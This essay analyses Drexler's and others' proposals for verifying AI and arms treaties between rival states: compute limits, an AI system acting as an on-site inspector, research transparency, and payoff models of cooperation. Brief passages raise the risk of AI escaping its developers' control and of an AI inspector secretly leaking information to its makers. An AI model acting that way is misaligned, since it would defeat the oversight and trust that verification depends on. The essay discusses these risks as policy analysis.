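In related research, *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) uses machine learning to estimate the size of very small nuclear tests from the radiation they leave. The paper stresses that the method would need other supporting evidence, and that the inspecting side fully controls only the training of the models. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) cites a design closer to Drexler's, in which a neural network would evaluate encrypted warhead measurements without decrypting them.

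None of these methods can show that the template is genuine. If the host supplies a dummy as the template and then presents identical dummies, every comparison will succeed. Inspectors could reduce this risk by taking the template from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, which a state would be reluctant to arm with a fake, and then keeping it under seal. They would also need to know that the neutron source works as agreed and that nobody has swapped the objects. Even a perfect comparison covers only declared warheads, so finding hidden ones would still require satellites, spies or searches. Drexler's list of tools includes no check on inputs, although checking them is much of the work in verifying warheads.

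### What could rivals show each other about AI?

Missile inspectors could take physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that AI has no equivalent, because methods for examining a model's internals cannot yet show conclusively what harm it might do. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore propose measuring computing power instead.

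The draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a ban on training any AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, less than some 2025 models used. Training above 10^22 operations would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips at a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a hidden cluster of that size would be of limited use for cheating.

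The draft includes several protections for secrets. Inspectors could not remove data from a training site, and sensitive facilities could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. After a search of a suspected site, inspectors would pass on only what concerned the agreement. But the coalition's technical body would have to give everything it received to the United States and China, the two countries with the most to hide from each other.

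The rules for searching suspected sites have a larger gap, because as drafted either the United States or China could veto a search of its own territory. Each country would face at most twenty such searches a year and would have to open the site within 24 hours, but every search would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model these searches, a search goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

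Scher and colleagues believe the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though they concede that the political will is missing. Some parts are established practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Methods for checking what a chip is doing are much less mature. Janet Egan, a security researcher interviewed with Fist, says that an owner of current chips can often prove a claim about what the chips ran, and that researchers have early methods for distinguishing training a model from running one by signals such as energy use. A state could still leave hidden chips undeclared, and one that owned the machines would be well placed to use the physical attacks that broke secure enclaves in 2025.

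Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest using an AI system as the inspector. It would read a project's code and commands on site, then report only whether the project complied with the agreed limits. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible" and describe no test of it. An AI has a clear advantage over a human inspector because it could be made to forget what it had read. A yes-or-no answer also carries only one bit of information, which leaves almost no room for smuggling out secrets.

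This raises the same problems as the warhead template. The host must be sure that the AI has no hidden way to send information out, and the other side must be sure that the host has not tampered with it. Someone must also establish that the code the AI reads is the code the chips run. Trust is even harder here because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A government would be admitting an inspector on behalf of a rival that was prepared to sabotage the site if the inspection found a violation.

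This proposal resembles Drexler's pattern discovery but does not come from him. In his essays on rivalry, he claims more broadly that AI systems excel at detection and monitoring and can help design ways to check agreements while protecting legitimate secrets.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes nearly the opposite approach in Plan A, its July 2026 proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Under its central mechanism, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*, everyone could see anything an AI researcher can see, such as training code or model designs, and run any experiment a researcher can run. If one country disliked what another was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. Some things would stay secret, including customer data and the models' weights, which are the numbers produced by training that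 someone would need to copy a model. Even the researchers would have no direct access to the weights.

Cotra's case for such openness is also an argument against relying on selective disclosure too early. She works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and helped run its study of the risk that AI companies could lose control of their models. METR could only ask the companies questions with an obvious link to that risk, so it had no room to discover dangers it had not already thought of. The companies could also redact their answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the full material. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove, and that producing and publishing better evidence is more urgent.

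A warhead inspector can ask whether two objects match, but nobody has yet found an equally precise question for determining whether an AI project is safe. Drexler's pattern discovery would not need such a question, but outside scientists would still have to accept the AI's judgement without seeing the evidence, which Cotra wants to avoid.

She acknowledges that under total openness, companies would lose most of the value of their trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects governments to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

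## Would verification lead rivals to cooperate?

Reliable treaty verification is useful only to rivals who want a treaty. Drexler argues that advanced AI will give the great powers reasons to want one. No state can be confident of winning an AI arms race, growing wealth will make dominance less valuable, and verified defences could make attack pointless, a military balance he calls defensive stability. The uncertainty about who would win already exists, but the wealth and the defences are forecasts.

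### Uncertainty and abundance

A state that races for dominance is betting on things it cannot know. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler says these include what the next AI systems will do, whether computing power will remain a bottleneck, and what a rival has built in secret or stolen. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Secrecy even keeps policy analysts from knowing how much their own side knows.

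A government that cannot tell how far its rival has progressed has good reason to doubt anyone who promises victory, but weaker reason to stop racing, because it also cannot tell whether the rival has stopped.

Drexler made an argument about abundance in an earlier essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (dated 13 August 2024 in the *AI Prospects* archive), and restates it in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. If AI could make the world's resources a thousand times larger, he argues, the difference between capturing 50% and 90% of them would matter less than making sure the growth happened. He assumes logarithmic utility, meaning each doubling of wealth adds the same benefit.

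Suppose a country holds half of the world's resources today, and the total grows 1,000-fold. If the country keeps its half, its wealth also grows 1,000-fold, and if it takes 90%, its wealth grows 1,800-fold. On a logarithmic scale where today's position is 0 and the 90% share is 100, the half share scores about 92. If the country could safely keep half, it would be foolish to risk that share for another 8 points.

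By the same arithmetic, a country left with only 10% would be 200 times richer than today and would score about 71. Its government would still be afraid, because the winner might be able to take the rest. Drexler accepts this limit, writing that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security".

### The security dilemma

Drexler wants to escape a problem that the political scientist Robert Jervis described in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without alarming the neighbours, but states have fewer ways to protect themselves without threatening others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

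How severe the dilemma is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether forces built for attack look different from forces built for defence. If attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the forces apart, each state must treat its neighbour's weapons as a threat and may want to strike first. If attack has the advantage but the forces look different, a peaceful state can at least show that it is peaceful. If defence has the advantage but the forces look alike, states stay suspicious, though a modest army is enough to keep them safe. States are safest when defence has the advantage and everyone can tell the forces apart.

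Drexler forecasts that AI could move the great powers from the most dangerous of these four worlds to the safest. AI-driven industry would supply the defences, and treaty verification would show that they could only defend. Suppose two states each build a million armed drones, and software confines one of the fleets to its owner's territory. The fleets look identical from outside. Inspectors would have to confirm that the restriction exists and that nobody can remove it quickly, which is hard when the inspected state owns the drones.

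Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Inspections make a successful surprise less likely and defences make it less harmful, so Drexler's proposal needs both.

### What comes first, and when to change course

Drexler is more confident about the order in which capabilities will arrive than about their dates. He gives the order, with his reasons, in a footnote to *Don’t Bet the Future*:

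1. Provably secure software comes first, because AI is already improving quickly at coding and proving theorems.
2. Structured transparency follows, because it depends on trustworthy software.
3. Enormous productive capacity takes longer, because manufacturing systems are harder to develop than software or networks of sensors.
4. Rapid design, deployment and adaptation of new systems at scale has to wait for that productive capacity.
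5. Overwhelming deployment of verifiably defensive systems comes last, because it depends on everything above.

He adds that fast progress could shorten the timetable without changing the order of the steps. The proofs that AI produced about real software in 2026 fit the first step. The second step can sometimes proceed without the first, since the neutron test for warheads uses detectors that contain no electronics.

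The later steps are more worrying. Factories that can make interceptors in huge numbers can also make missiles, and nothing in Drexler's sequence ensures that verified defences come before new weapons. For some time, states could be able to build vast offensive forces while having only transparency to reassure each other.

Drexler considers it unrealistic to ask governments to stop competing now, so in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (December 2024) he proposes what he calls a late pivot. Governments would keep competing while some of their analysts prepared a defensive alternative, and would switch to it when the growing danger broke the old consensus. Preparation would include technical studies of defences and inspections, research on how national interests might change, and contacts with influential analysts on the other side. Once leaders were ready, AI would help work out the details,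 and military forces might be changed in years or even months rather than decades.

This is politically easier because nobody in power has to agree to anything yet. Drexler also expects arms companies and intelligence agencies to find plenty of work building the defensive systems, because much of the technology for attack can also be used for defence. But if an industry can switch from building offensive systems to defensive ones within months, it can probably switch back as quickly, so inspectors would need to monitor what the factories could make next as well as what they had already made.

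### Pressing a rival to cooperate

*Coercive Cooperation* is Drexler's proposal for a government that sees the case for defensive stability before its rival does. That government would pressure the rival into an arrangement that benefits both, whereas ordinary coercion tries to extract a concession. The pressure is meant to overcome ignorance of what is feasible, military institutions organised around winning, and fear that the other side will exploit any move towards cooperation.

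Drexler thinks governments rarely consider mutual security because they assume it is impossible. Jervis gives an example of a similar omission. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared the results if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build one, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

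Drexler explains what sort of pressure he means with a distinction from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. A threat is a promise to punish, which may harm the side that carries it out, while a warning describes what a side would do anyway. "If you attack our homeland, we will defend ourselves" is a warning, and nobody doubts it. A promise to answer an attack on an ally with a nuclear strike is a threat, and a rival may doubt it because keeping it could be ruinous. Drexler prefers warnings about the arms race itself, since the danger of national destruction is real whether or not anyone threatens it.

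The distinction is less clear when the rival refuses. Drexler writes that a state that understands mutual security and still rejects it may have hostile intentions, and that stepping up military preparations would then be a natural response. But the rival would see only that its opponent was arming, and it might have refused for reasons other than hostility, as Iraq did when it obstructed inspectors to protect Saddam Hussein.

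### Testing the payoffs

Drexler sets out the choice in a table of invented payoffs. In each cell below, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| | B cooperates | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks dominance** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so they don't on their own support Drexler's claim that informed and rational states with confidence in each other would choose to cooperate. If A is sure that B will cooperate, A gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by seeking dominance. If B seeks dominance, A gets −100 by cooperating, while seeking dominance too gives it at least some chance of winning. A does better by seeking dominance in either case, and so does B, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

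Treaty verification could change the result. The rest of this calculation uses assumptions that are not Drexler's. Suppose one side secretly bids for dominance while the other cooperates, and inspectors detect the bid in time with probability q. Detection puts both sides into an even race, worth 0 to each. A secret bid is then worth 100(1 − q) on average, so cooperation is stable if

95 > 100(1 − q), or q > 5%

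That is an undemanding standard. Inspectors who would catch only one bid in ten could keep the peace between two states that already trusted each other. But mutual racing is stable too, because a state that cooperates with a racing rival expects −100(1 − q), which is worse than 0 unless detection is certain. If p is the chance, in A's opinion, that B is racing, A should cooperate only if

p < (100q − 5)/95

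The table shows this limit on suspicion in the basic case and two variations. In the first variation, the race is so dangerous that each side values it at −50. In the second, defences reduce the gain from a successful bid from 100 to 20 and reduce the victim's loss by the same amount.

| Chance of detection in time | Basic case | Dangerous race | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never cooperate | never cooperate | 79% |
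| 10% | 5% | 18% | 81% |
| 50% | 47% | 74% | 89% |
| 90% | 89% | 96% | 98% |

With weak inspections, even slight suspicion is enough to restart the race. Making both sides more aware of the danger helps, which supports Drexler's preference for warnings. Strong defences help most, and in this example they make cooperation worthwhile even without detection. But they would arrive last of the measures on Drexler's list, so during the transition states would have to rely on inspections and awareness of the danger.

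Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reached a more hopeful result five months before *Coercive Cooperation*. They consider a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that even the winner would be in danger, because the race could provoke a war, the system could escape control, or the few people who controlled it could overthrow democracy at home. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and racing alone is worth only 2, so neither side wants to cheat a cooperative rival, and cooperation can work even if verification is far from perfect.

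For this to work, leaders would have to believe in those dangers, and belief may not be enough. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. They predict that the government will still build it if it also sees a 20% chance that China will do so if the United States doesn't.

### Where the argument could fail

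One objection is that defence may never gain the advantage. Drexler replies that the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" is misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy attack and defence on a similar scale. If a verified treaty kept the number of missiles low while factories produced interceptors by the million, defence could win even if each interceptor cost more than the missile it stopped. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that interceptors cost too much, but it assumes that the limits on missiles already hold. He also calls it a truism that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", but the dispute is over whether anyone could position them properly.

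Telling defence from attack may also be harder than Drexler suggests. In 1932 Germany claimed that French forts were offensive, which has some logic, since an army with a secure base can attack more freely. Katzke and Futerman limit their proposed treaty to superintelligence projects because they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. AI's military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable, and factories that can make almost anything would pose the same problem for inspectors.

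Nuclear weapons make the timing of new defences especially delicate. Each nuclear power is now safe from the others partly because it could retaliate. Jervis counted such mutual deterrence, where neither side can protect itself, among the more stable arrangements, and warned that an invulnerable state could use its safety to exploit others. If only one country had a missile shield, its rivals would fear this. Drexler therefore wants both sides to deploy defences together. He considers deterrence too fragile to rely on for ever, but during the transition he proposes, a small lead in defences could look like preparation for an attack.

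Drexler recognises that a state might strike first if it believes it is losing the race. In one footnote he describes nuclear explosions high above the sea off a rival's coast, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy data centres far inland without directly killing anyone. The attacker might gamble that the rival would retaliate in kind but not escalate. Clear evidence about who is ahead could therefore start a war, even though it might seem to make the race safer.

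Promises may not reassure such a rival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that would hold a government to its word today might be trivial once AI had made that government far more powerful, and its leaders or their aims could change. Patell and Guest conclude that credible promises would be very difficult to make if everyone is certain that the United States will gain decisive power. They are more hopeful if rivals doubt that such power is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that it would be used against them. In that case modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack, but only while the doubt lasted.

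Leaders may also want victory for its own sake. Drexler concedes in a footnote that the small gap between the values of cooperation (95) and dominance (100) may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil, etc." He replies, not very seriously, that each side can enjoy thwarting the other's supposed plans for world domination. If leaders valued dominance at 120 instead of 100, cooperation would be stable only if inspectors had about a 21% chance of detecting a bid for dominance in time. At 200, they would need more than a 52% chance. A government that wants a particular territory badly enough may refuse any share of a larger economy in exchange.

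### How readers have responded

The posts name few concrete systems. Drexler describes a late pivot that moves from preparation through a tipping point to a new equilibrium, but he doesn't specify a weapon to ban, a sensor to install or a crisis that changes anyone's mind. He explains that real options will be as complex as other large systems of people and machines. He is probably right, but one worked example would give military planners something to criticise.

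In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt defends the approach as "strategic judo". He reads Drexler as trying to shape the situation so that powerful governments will pursue good outcomes out of self-interest, rather than trying to provide a detailed plan. He thinks most dismissals attack a simplified version of what Drexler wrote, but his own list of work he would like to see includes realistic scenarios for the strategic transformation.

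*Framework for a Hypercapable World* drew particular complaints of vagueness, with some readers objecting online that its broad metaphors do not explain how anything would work. Drexler published it around the end of 2025. He says in it that Claude identified and summarised the core of the series, and that he steered and edited the result. Cotton-Barratt advises newcomers to start with whichever topic interests them.

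Drexler's forecasting record also came up in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. One critic cited a review of predictions that seven futurists made in 1995, in which Drexler came last. He had expected that by 2026 people would have molecular assemblers and uploaded minds, and that much of the economy would be outside the solar system. A defender replied that in 1986 he correctly predicted a global hypertext system within a decade, and that he has almost stopped predicting dates. His order of capabilities avoids dates but is still a forecast, and the old errors are a reason to check each dependency. Another reader counted structured transparency among Drexler's most valuable ideas, as a way to make commitments verifiable and calm arms races.

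A later proposal for European governments explicitly adopts coercive cooperation. France, Britain and their partners would press the United States and China to put most advanced computing under shared international control. They would announce in advance a series of escalating responses, from measures such as trade restrictions to, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. The proposal's author calls this a warning. The final step is closer to a threat under Schelling's distinction, as Drexler explains it, because attacking a nuclear power could be disastrous for the attacker, and the other side might doubt that it would follow through.
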